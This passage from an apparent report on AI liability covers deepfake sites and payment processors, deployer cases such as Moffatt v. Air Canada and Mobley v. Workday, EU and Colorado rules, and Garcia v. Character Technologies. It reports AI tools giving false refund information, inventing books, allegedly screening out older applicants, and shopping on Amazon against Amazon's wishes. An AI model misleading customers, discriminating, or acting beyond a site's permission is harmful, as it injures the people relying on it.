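By then, payment firms had changed what Civitai allowed. Civitai later wrote that in January 2025 they had told it to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. It tried to compromise by banning incest and several fetishes, stopping people from earning money from content showing real people, and making that content harder to find, as described in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

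This didn't satisfy Civitai's card processor, which withdrew on 22 May, a day earlier than it had said, according to the site's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Civitai banned models of real people the same month. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited payment pressure and new laws.

The ban didn't bring back card payments. Civitai turned to cryptocurrency and bank transfers, and later planned a separate site without adult content for customers who wanted to pay by card. In July a competitor, Tensor.Art, also restricted adult and celebrity models, calling the restrictions temporary. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concludes that makers of such models were running out of easy places to host them.

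Pressure from the payment firms got Civitai to change its rules within months, after journalists had criticised its deepfakes since 2023. But the firms objected to adult content in general, not specifically to abuse of real people, so Civitai got no card service in return for removing the most harmful models. Sites have little financial reason to be careful if payment firms treat careful and careless ones the same.

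A site may find it harder to survive losing a server than losing a card processor. Civitai found other ways to take payments after losing its card processor, while MrDeepfakes blamed its closure partly on data it lost when its provider withdrew.

### Whether the harm falls or moves

The best before-and-after figures come from *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes closed a week later. The paper examines what followed on three other sites, 4chan and two that it keeps anonymous.

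To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they used a method called synthetic control:

1. They counted weekly posts in each section of a site from November 2024.
2. They combined other pornographic sections of the same site, with different weights, so that the mixture closely followed the deepfake section before the two events.
3. They treated the mixture's later path as an estimate of what the deepfake section would have done without the events.
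4. They repeated the calculation for the other sections, as if each had been the affected one, to see whether the deepfake section's change was unusual.

| Site and section | Average weekly posts above or below the estimate | Size of the change, ranked against other sections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
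| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved the activity to other sites. The figures are good evidence that activity did not fall sharply on these three sites, but weaker evidence that it moved. The increase on Site A began in mid-March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for much of late April. With only ten sections to compare on 4chan, even a first-place ranking could easily be due to chance.

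The increase also seems too large to have come mostly from people who used to post on MrDeepfakes. That site had 48,734 posts in about seven years, an average of roughly 130 a week, while Site A alone gained 737 a week. Site A also gained about 111 newly active contributors a week, or about 2,560 over the 23 weeks after the events. That is more than the 1,880 people who had ever posted on MrDeepfakes, though some of the 2,560 were returning users. Some of the many MrDeepfakes visitors who had never posted may have started posting elsewhere. But AI tools were also improving quickly in 2025, which would increase deepfake posts without affecting most other kinds of pornography. The closure may still have kept the total lower than it would otherwise have been, an effect this study couldn't detect.

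The evidence on Civitai's ban is thinner. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in 4chan posts about models and other tools in July and August 2025, and suggest that people may have moved there from Civitai. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't compare the rise with posting before the ban.

Activity has also moved to other sites after earlier bans and closures. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community in 2018. That same year, two large sex-advertising sites closed after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking, and within months offshore sites had more advertisements and visitors.

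These figures all describe committed users, who will learn new software or follow a community to another site. Nobody seems to have measured what happens when a teenager sees an advertisement, tries to pay by card and can't. Some would find another service, but others would probably give up, because buying cryptocurrency takes time and may require proof of age. Cutting off suppliers is therefore likely to hurt commercial nudify services more than the forums.

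### Lawful work that payment firms cut off

The main objection to using payment firms to police sites is that they can cut off a site's income without a hearing, published reasons or an appeal, and their decisions often affect lawful work. The subscription site Fansly effectively banned "furries", people who dress as or draw human-like animals, because payment firms classed some furry material as simulated bestiality, according to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*. Games and art on the site Itch.io have come under similar pressure.

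Payment firms can also turn away lawful businesses while serving abusive ones. In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, nearly a quarter of the industry's workers and businesses said the payment company Stripe had banned them. The association's Mike Stabile complained to 404 Media that Stripe was nonetheless processing payments for AI platforms that exploited adult performers' images.

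In the United States, pressure from officials also raises a constitutional problem. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. The attorneys general's polite request is probably constitutional. South Carolina's warning of legal consequences comes closer to coercion, although officials may threaten to enforce a law that a company is breaking.

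The reply is that a nudify service is very different from an art site. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* strongly criticizes payment firms, but still distinguishes the Itch.io games from the Civitai models that people used to harm real women. A payment firm can refuse a website that advertises undressing people in photographs without judging taste or artistic value. These sellers are also hard to find, so waiting for a court to act against them could take years.

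This reply is convincing for services with no other purpose, but not for mixed sites like Civitai, which host much lawful work. For those sites, payment firms should have to name the content they object to, allow a short time to remove it, hear an appeal, and restore service once the site has complied. Civitai could then have regained card payments by banning models of real people, and would have had a financial reason to enforce the ban.

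## Businesses that deploy someone else's model

A deployer usually deals directly with the people whom an AI tool harms, because it uses the tool on its own customers, job applicants or readers. A hosting site or payment firm rarely does. The deployer also chose to use AI for the task. But it can't see much of what shapes the model's behaviour, and its contract with the supplier often requires it to pay when something goes wrong.

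### What a deployer controls

Suppose an airline rents a language model for its help chat. The airline decides the chatbot's purpose, and could limit it to flight times and baggage rules. It writes the instructions, supplies the policy pages the chatbot should use, and decides whether the chatbot is open to everyone or only to logged-in customers. It also decides whether an employee checks answers before customers see them.

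The airline can't see the training data or the instructions that other companies have added, and the supplier may change the model without telling it. Asking the model to explain a bad answer doesn't help much. Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation will sound plausible but may have no connection to the truth.

Despite these gaps, the airline can usually detect errors even when it can't tell what causes them. It knows its own refund policy, so it can ask the chatbot a few hundred typical questions and count the wrong answers. If 300 randomly chosen questions produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is about 3 ÷ 300). With 200,000 conversations a year, that could still mean up to 2,000 wrong answers, and the airline would have to repeat the test whenever the model or the policy changed. But the test needs only a few days of staff time and no help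 from the supplier, so not knowing how the model works is a poor excuse for a wrong answer about the airline's own prices.

Human review can catch some of the remaining errors, but reviewers may start approving whatever the AI suggests. Reed and colleagues consider it the business's job to prevent this through training and the way it organises the work.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot's answer, reproduced in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), invited customers who had "already travelled" to apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the page linked in the answer excluded requests made after the trip.

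Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought two one-way tickets, for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars. An employee had said on the phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund within a week and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

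Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The well-known version of Air Canada's argument is therefore Rivers's interpretation.

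Rivers rejected that argument on 14 February 2024, finding that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an inaccurate or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance on the statement and a resulting loss. Air Canada pointed out that the right information was on another page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know which part of the website to trust, and shouldn't have to check one part against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but didn't submit them.

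The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. Rivers seems to have made two small mistakes in adding up the fares. By the decision's own figures, Moffatt paid $1,640.36 and would have paid $969.48 at the bereavement rate, but Rivers put these totals at $1,630.36 and $979.48. Moffatt therefore probably received $20 too little.

The ruling is well known but has limited weight as a precedent. Small-claims decisions like this don't bind other courts, and neither side had an outside lawyer. The chatbot may also have been repeating a script, since Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and Air Canada gave no information about how it worked, though Rivers's reasoning would apply equally to generated text. The outcome is less clear for a company that tested its chatbot carefully and missed a rare error. It could argue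 that it took reasonable care, but Rivers's statement about responsibility for the whole website seems to set a stricter standard.

Because the deployer was held responsible, Moffatt never had to find out who built the chatbot, which is a big advantage for a customer with a few hundred dollars at stake.

### Mobley v. Workday

Job applicants in the United States are suing the supplier instead. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, some of them to screen job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability.

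The federal laws in the case apply to employers, employment agencies and their agents. Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court didn't accept that Workday was an employment agency either, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that Workday was its customers' agent, because they had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. The July 2024 ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the software discriminated.

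In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that Workday's liability under that law doesn't depend on whether its customers are liable. A supplier is directly responsible for its own part in the regulated activity. Lin also held that the law could cover applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools in the state.

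The case is now about whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

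Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. It says each customer chooses whether to turn on and how to set up the three disputed features, which compare applications with job requirements or find past applicants. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature (about 18% of the total) and nearly 500 that didn't.

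This is a strong argument against treating all 15,000 people alike, but it doesn't show that the features made no difference. Most applications to most employers end in rejection or silence, so the relevant question is whether older applicants did worse where the features were on. That is hard to test because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include ages. Applicants also can't normally tell whether an employer used the features, though Workday and the employer can.

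Air Canada argued that responsibility lay with its chatbot, and Workday argues that it lies with the businesses that use its software. If courts accepted both defences, a job applicant might have nobody to sue when a recruiter rejected them by approving the software's ranking without reading their application. Treating the supplier as the employer's agent lets the applicant sue the supplier without releasing the employer from liability.

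### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies most of its duties for deployers to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Software that ranks job applicants usually counts as high-risk, but an airline's help chat normally doesn't, so these duties wouldn't have helped Moffatt.

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to:

- use it according to the provider's instructions;
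- assign trained people with the authority to oversee it;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the purpose;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to create a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell other people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them.

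These duties fit what a deployer can see and change. The provider has heavier ones, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment before the system goes on the market. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
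3. It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

In the first case, a contract can divide the duties differently. The third case could surprise a small business. For example, a recruitment firm that asks a general chatbot to rank applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system without having written any software.

The original provider must then give the new provider information and technical help, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. One line in its terms could therefore leave the recruitment firm with a provider's duties and little help beyond the general documentation that model developers must give businesses that build on their models. The exception is fair to a developer that never wanted its chatbot to rank applicants, but it also lets developers easily avoid the duty to help when they know that many customers ignore the restriction.

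These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. After a political agreement in May to delay them (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026), an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products like medical devices. Until the rules apply, European applicants have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

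### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* defines the technology as software that processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or ranking, used to make or guide a decision about an individual. The law applies if the software "materially influences" a decision about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. For jobs, it covers only work that may create an employer-employee relationship, so the law might not cover software that selects freelancers.

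| | EU AI Act | Colorado |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | December 2027 for most high-risk uses | 1 January 2027 |
| Before a decision | The deployer tells people about the system | The deployer gives clear notice |
| Human role | Trained people oversee the system | A person can reconsider a bad result on request |
| After a bad result | Explanation on request, for many uses | Plain explanation within 30 days, and a chance to correct wrong data |
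| Supplier's help | Instructions and documentation | Intended uses, known limits, types of training data |

The European rules try to prevent bad decisions, while Colorado's mostly help people challenge them afterwards. A Colorado employer could send every notice on time while using a tool that disadvantages older applicants, though ordinary discrimination law would still apply. But employers there will have to tell people they turn down what part the software played, which could give them information the applicants in *Mobley* lack.

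People can't sue under Colorado's new AI law itself. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. In discrimination cases under other state laws, developers and deployers share liability according to their fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended, which gives developers a reason to describe the intended uses narrowly.

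The meaning of "materially influence" is still disputed. The attorney general's office asked in August whether to set a low or a high threshold. A low one would cover many tools that only sort files, while a high one would let an employer claim that its recruiter barely looked at the score. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asks for the October draft to be narrowed and the rules delayed, and objects that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding.

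In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by xAI could delay Colorado's AI law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the law's starting date in *A view from DC* (2026).

### What contracts change

A supplier's standard contract usually shifts risk to the deployer, partly through a usage policy that limits what the customer may do with the model and often requires checks. Anthropic's policy in 2025, for example, required a qualified professional to review certain consumer-facing output in fields such as law, health care and journalism. A customer that skips the review breaks the contract, so the supplier can blame the customer for the harm.

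Large AI suppliers commonly indemnify business customers against copyright claims over the model's output, meaning they promise to cover the customer's losses from those claims. They rarely offer this protection for false statements or discrimination, and customers often have to indemnify the supplier against claims about how they used the model. In other cases, a liability cap limits what the supplier pays, often to the fees from the previous 12 months.

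Suppose a small travel agency pays $300 a month for a chatbot, which wrongly promises refunds to 500 customers. If each customer loses $650, about what the tribunal awarded Moffatt, the agency owes $325,000. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, the supplier owes the agency at most $3,600, or about 1% of that amount. The supplier may owe nothing, because standard terms also disclaim any promise that the chatbot's answers are accurate.

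Suppliers can defend the cap because they don't know what a customer will promise through a chatbot, and a $300 service can't include unlimited insurance. The agency could also have limited its chatbot to questions it had tested. The argument is weaker if an update makes the model worse for thousands of small businesses at once, because only the supplier can fix the model, but under the cap it pays for little of the damage.

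An audit right lets a customer inspect a supplier's records, tests or security. A large bank can negotiate for one, but a travel agency usually can't. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms' contracts for critical technology services must include rights of access, inspection and audit, so even a fairly small bank can insist on them. Extending these rights to every deployer would be expensive if each one sent its own inspectors. A shared independent audit would be more practical for small businesses, provided they could read the results.

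A contract between the agency and its supplier doesn't bind the customer who received the wrong answer. Colorado's new law also voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving automated decisions (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a supplier in Workday's position couldn't use its contract to make a small employer pay for the supplier's share of the fault. Lawmakers could void similar clauses for other harms, but suppliers would probably raise their prices, and some might stop serving small customers.

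### Newsrooms

A newspaper can publish AI-written text without knowing it. On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which didn't exist. The invented titles looked plausible because they were attributed to real authors. The list came in a supplement from King Features, a company that sells content to newspapers. King Features had hired a freelance writer, who used AI and later admitted he hadn't checked the result. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* published the list too.

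The *Sun-Times* removed the supplement from its digital edition and told subscribers it wouldn't charge them for it. It also promised to check outside content more carefully and label it clearly. King Features, which said it had a strict policy against using AI, stopped working with the freelancer.

The policy failed because nobody checked whether the writer had followed it. Any of the companies could have found the error in minutes by looking up a few titles. The newspaper put its name on the list, so readers reasonably blamed it, whatever its agreement with King Features said. The harm was small, but a false accusation of a crime could reach print the same way.

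Since August 2026, the AI Act has required publishers in the EU to label deepfakes and to disclose AI-generated text about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This gives newsrooms a good reason to review AI text, but readers can't tell whether an editor checked every fact or only the spelling.

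### Agents that act online

Chatbots give advice, but AI agents can also take actions, such as buying a ticket. Reed and colleagues explain that the user of an agent sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. A business may therefore give a sensible instruction and still get a result it didn't expect or want.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided who accesses a website when an agent does the browsing. The case concerned Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how it works:

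1. The user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse the pictures and send back instructions.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity refused to add an identifying signal that would have let Amazon block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and won an injunction in March.

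The Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that this word means a person. The assistant is a tool, however advanced, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the person who accessed Amazon was the user. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but a further decision on 10 September left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the trial court.

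The judges wrote that they did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for injuries its assistant causes. The result also depends on how Perplexity built the product. If the browser had run on Perplexity's own computers, the company's servers would have contacted Amazon directly, and the court might have decided differently, even though the user might not notice any difference.

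The ruling also creates a risk for users, including businesses that use agents. McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, but the law professor Eric Goldman asks in comments on the same page whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A shop whose agent ignores a website's ban on automated buying could therefore lose its account or face a claim for breach of contract, even if no one at the shop had read the ban.

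The ruling doesn't decide who pays for an agent's mistaken order. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have known that the system was acting in an unintended way. It would bind businesses only in countries that adopted it. Under that rule, a shop whose agent ordered 1,000 printer cartridges instead of ten would have to pay unless the seller should have noticed the mistake. The rule is sensible when the seller's staff read the orders, but harder to apply if the seller uses an agent too.

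## Who pays the injured person

An AI tool can hurt someone so seriously that correcting the mistake does little to help. Suppose an app uses another company's AI model to estimate insulin doses from photographs of meals. The app gets one estimate badly wrong, and a man with diabetes spends a month in hospital. He needs money, and he probably can't tell whether the app maker or the model supplier is at fault. He will want to sue both, and perhaps the store that sold him the app.

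### Negligence, strict liability and shared debts

To win a negligence claim, the man has to prove that a company owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused his injury. Under strict product liability, he has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured him. He doesn't have to show what the maker's engineers should have done differently, because the maker can be liable even if it was careful.

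If two companies are liable for the same injury, the law may make each pay only its own share. Under joint and several liability, however, each owes the injured person the full amount. That person can collect from whichever company has money, but can't collect more than the total. The company that paid can then claim the other's share from it, which lawyers call recourse.

### What the new EU rules cover

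The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. As first published, it covered products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December, so the new rules also cover products put on the market on 9 December.

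Older products stay under the 1985 law. An AI system already on sale comes under the new rules if an update, or its own continued learning, substantially modifies it. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new danger or increases an existing one. Courts will probably have to decide soon whether putting a new model behind an existing chatbot is a substantial modification.

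The Directive treats software as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. So a hobbyist who uploads a free image model would normally owe nothing, but a company that builds the model into a paid app is liable for the model's defects.

People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use for work. They can't claim for property they use only for work. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the rules also end a €500 deductible for property damage. Companies can't claim for their own losses, and most of the harms in earlier cases aren't on the list.

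| Type of case | Main harm | Does the Directive cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI summary calls a publisher a scam | A company's reputation and sales | No |
| Chatbot misstates a refund policy | Lost money | No |
| Software unfairly rejects older job applicants | Discrimination | No |
| App makes a fake nude of a classmate | Loss of privacy, humiliation | Only if she develops a medically recognised condition |
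| App recommends a dangerous insulin dose | Physical injury | Yes, if the app is defective |

These victims can still use other laws, such as those on defamation or data protection. Even if a doctor diagnosed depression, the classmate would also have to show that the app was defective, although it did what its maker intended. The legal test is whether a product is as safe as the public is entitled to expect, so she has a reasonable but untested argument.

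Information is not a product under the Directive, so if the man had asked a general chatbot about his dose, its supplier could argue that a wrong answer is like a wrong sentence in an e-book. He could reply that the defect was in the software that wrote the answer. His argument seems stronger because, according to the Directive's introduction, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. A general warning about errors wouldn't protect the supplier, since warnings alone can't make a defective product safe.

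The European Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation.

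### Which companies the claimant can pursue

The Directive makes these companies liable:

1. The manufacturer of the product. This includes a company that puts its own name on someone else's product or substantially modifies it.
2. The manufacturer of a defective component, such as an AI model, if the component made the product defective and the product's maker agreed to its use.
3. The importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, if the manufacturer is based elsewhere.
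4. A company that stores, packs or ships the product, if there is no importer or representative.
5. A distributor, if the claimant can't identify any of these companies in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.
6. An online platform, on the same terms as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform or a trader under its control was providing the product.

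The man can sue the app maker and the model supplier together. An app store is harder to hold liable. Apple and Google take the payment and deliver the app, so they might look like the seller, but the listing names the developer. If a court did treat a store as a distributor, the store might not avoid liability by naming a developer in Hong Kong, because the rules require it to name a company in the EU. Stores would then have good reason to make foreign developers appoint an EU representative. Payment firms and advertising networks are not on the list.

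A supplier can't use its contract with the app maker to limit what it owes the man. It isn't liable, though, if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions. Either company can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A maker usually isn't liable for defects that arise after the sale, but it can be if they were caused by an update, or the lack of a safety update, while the software was still under its control. The man's carelessness can reduce his award, for example if he ignored an update that would have fixed the problem.

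### How the claimant gets evidence

If the man presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court can require the company to present technical records in an understandable form. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

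Once the injured person has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. This is the most useful rule for AI cases. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

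These rules should help, but each defendant has to hand over only the evidence it has. The app maker may have the photograph and the recommended dose, but not the supplier's test results. The Directive leaves disclosure by anyone outside the lawsuit to national law, so the man has a practical reason to sue the supplier too, even if the app maker can pay.

### Many countries are late

Each EU country must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. Austria has since consulted on a draft, but Januschewsky found that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

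A delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that missed the deadline, the man would have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. He might also sue the state for the delay, but that wouldn't get him paid quickly.

National laws will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not let makers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, and that Finland and Sweden propose easier tests for presuming a defect or its cause. Denmark wants to keep a rule that makes a distributor prove it didn't make the product dangerous. The rule could help people sue app stores there, if the courts accept that the Directive permits it. The UK is outside these rules, and the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation on reforming UK law runs until 14 January 2027.

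### When the app maker can't pay

Suppose the court awards the man €100,000, holding the app maker 60% responsible and the model supplier 40%. He can demand the full sum from either, because the Directive makes them jointly and severally liable. The split only determines what they owe each other.

| Situation | The man receives | App maker finally pays | Model supplier finally pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
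| Both can pay | €100,000 | €60,000 | €40,000 |
| App maker is insolvent; joint and several liability | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 |
| App maker is insolvent; each owes only its share | €40,000 | €0 | €40,000 |
| App maker is insolvent; supplier is not liable | €0 | €0 | €0 |

In the second case, the supplier can still claim €60,000 from the app maker. If the app maker's creditors get ten cents for each euro they are owed, the supplier recovers €6,000 and ends up paying €94,000.

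Somebody has to bear the loss, and the supplier chose its customer, while the man had no say in the arrangement. The supplier can still fairly object that it is paying for someone else's mistake. If a fifth of its customers could not pay, its expected cost for a case like this would rise from €40,000 to €52,000 (0.8 × €40,000 + 0.2 × €100,000). The extra cost gives the supplier a reason to check its customers' finances and safety measures, or to require them to have insurance. It might also refuse to serve small companies.

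The Directive also protects small companies that supply software components by letting a larger app maker agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from them. If the app maker then paid the whole €100,000, it couldn't recover the supplier's €40,000 share.

Joint and several liability doesn't help if only the insolvent company is liable. This could happen if the supplier shows that its model was safe and that the app maker had switched off the model's safeguards. The Directive lets countries create compensation schemes for people in this position, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.

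### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts don't agree on whether software is a product. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) presents a paper by the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc, who found that one state treated an online gambling app as a product and another didn't treat it as one. Duffourc adds that product law normally examines an object's fixed condition, which fits AI poorly because AI's behavior varies.

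The best-known chatbot case concerns Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 in February 2024. He had spent ten months using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and other roles. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed nearly all her claims to proceed. At that stage the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

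The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. Courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products, but Garcia also complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to block indecent content and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about design choices like these, rather than claims about the ideas in the conversations. She relied partly on a Florida ruling that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a case where a driver, allegedly distracted by it, hit someone.

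This distinction resembles the EU's line between software and information, and is just as hard to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot's design shapes what it writes. The *Garcia* ruling is narrower than Hilbert's description of it as treating an entire chatbot as a product. Conway also declined to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. She let the negligence claim continue because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

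Google didn't release the app, so Garcia sued it as a component supplier. In Florida, such a supplier can be liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product and this made the product defective and caused the harm. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, where the founders had worked, and that the app could not have run without Google's cloud computing and chips. Conway considered this enough for the case to continue. It would not have been enough if the app had only used technology that Google had made public.

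The judge also allowed a claim that Google knowingly helped the app maker, because Google's own researchers had allegedly warned about the dangers of its earlier chatbot model. Google denies designing or managing any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

As in the insulin example, the claim against Google mattered because of who could pay. Garcia alleged that a $2.7 billion deal in 2024, in which Google licensed the model and rehired the founders, left only "a shell of a company". If so, Google might have been the only company able to pay a large award.

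The ruling doesn't put every cloud company at risk. Conway noted that routine business services don't count as substantial help, and contrasted Google's tailored services with the ones Twitter offered to everyone. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) suggests considering similar factors for suppliers, including their expertise, whether they should have foreseen the use, and how far they took part in the outcome. A payment firm with a standard contract would probably avoid liability under either approach. Garcia didn't sue Apple, although Apple's store carried the app, and her case against Google didn't depend on Google's app store.

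The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. ABC17 News reports that they also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. Settling spared the families a long trial, but it meant no jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

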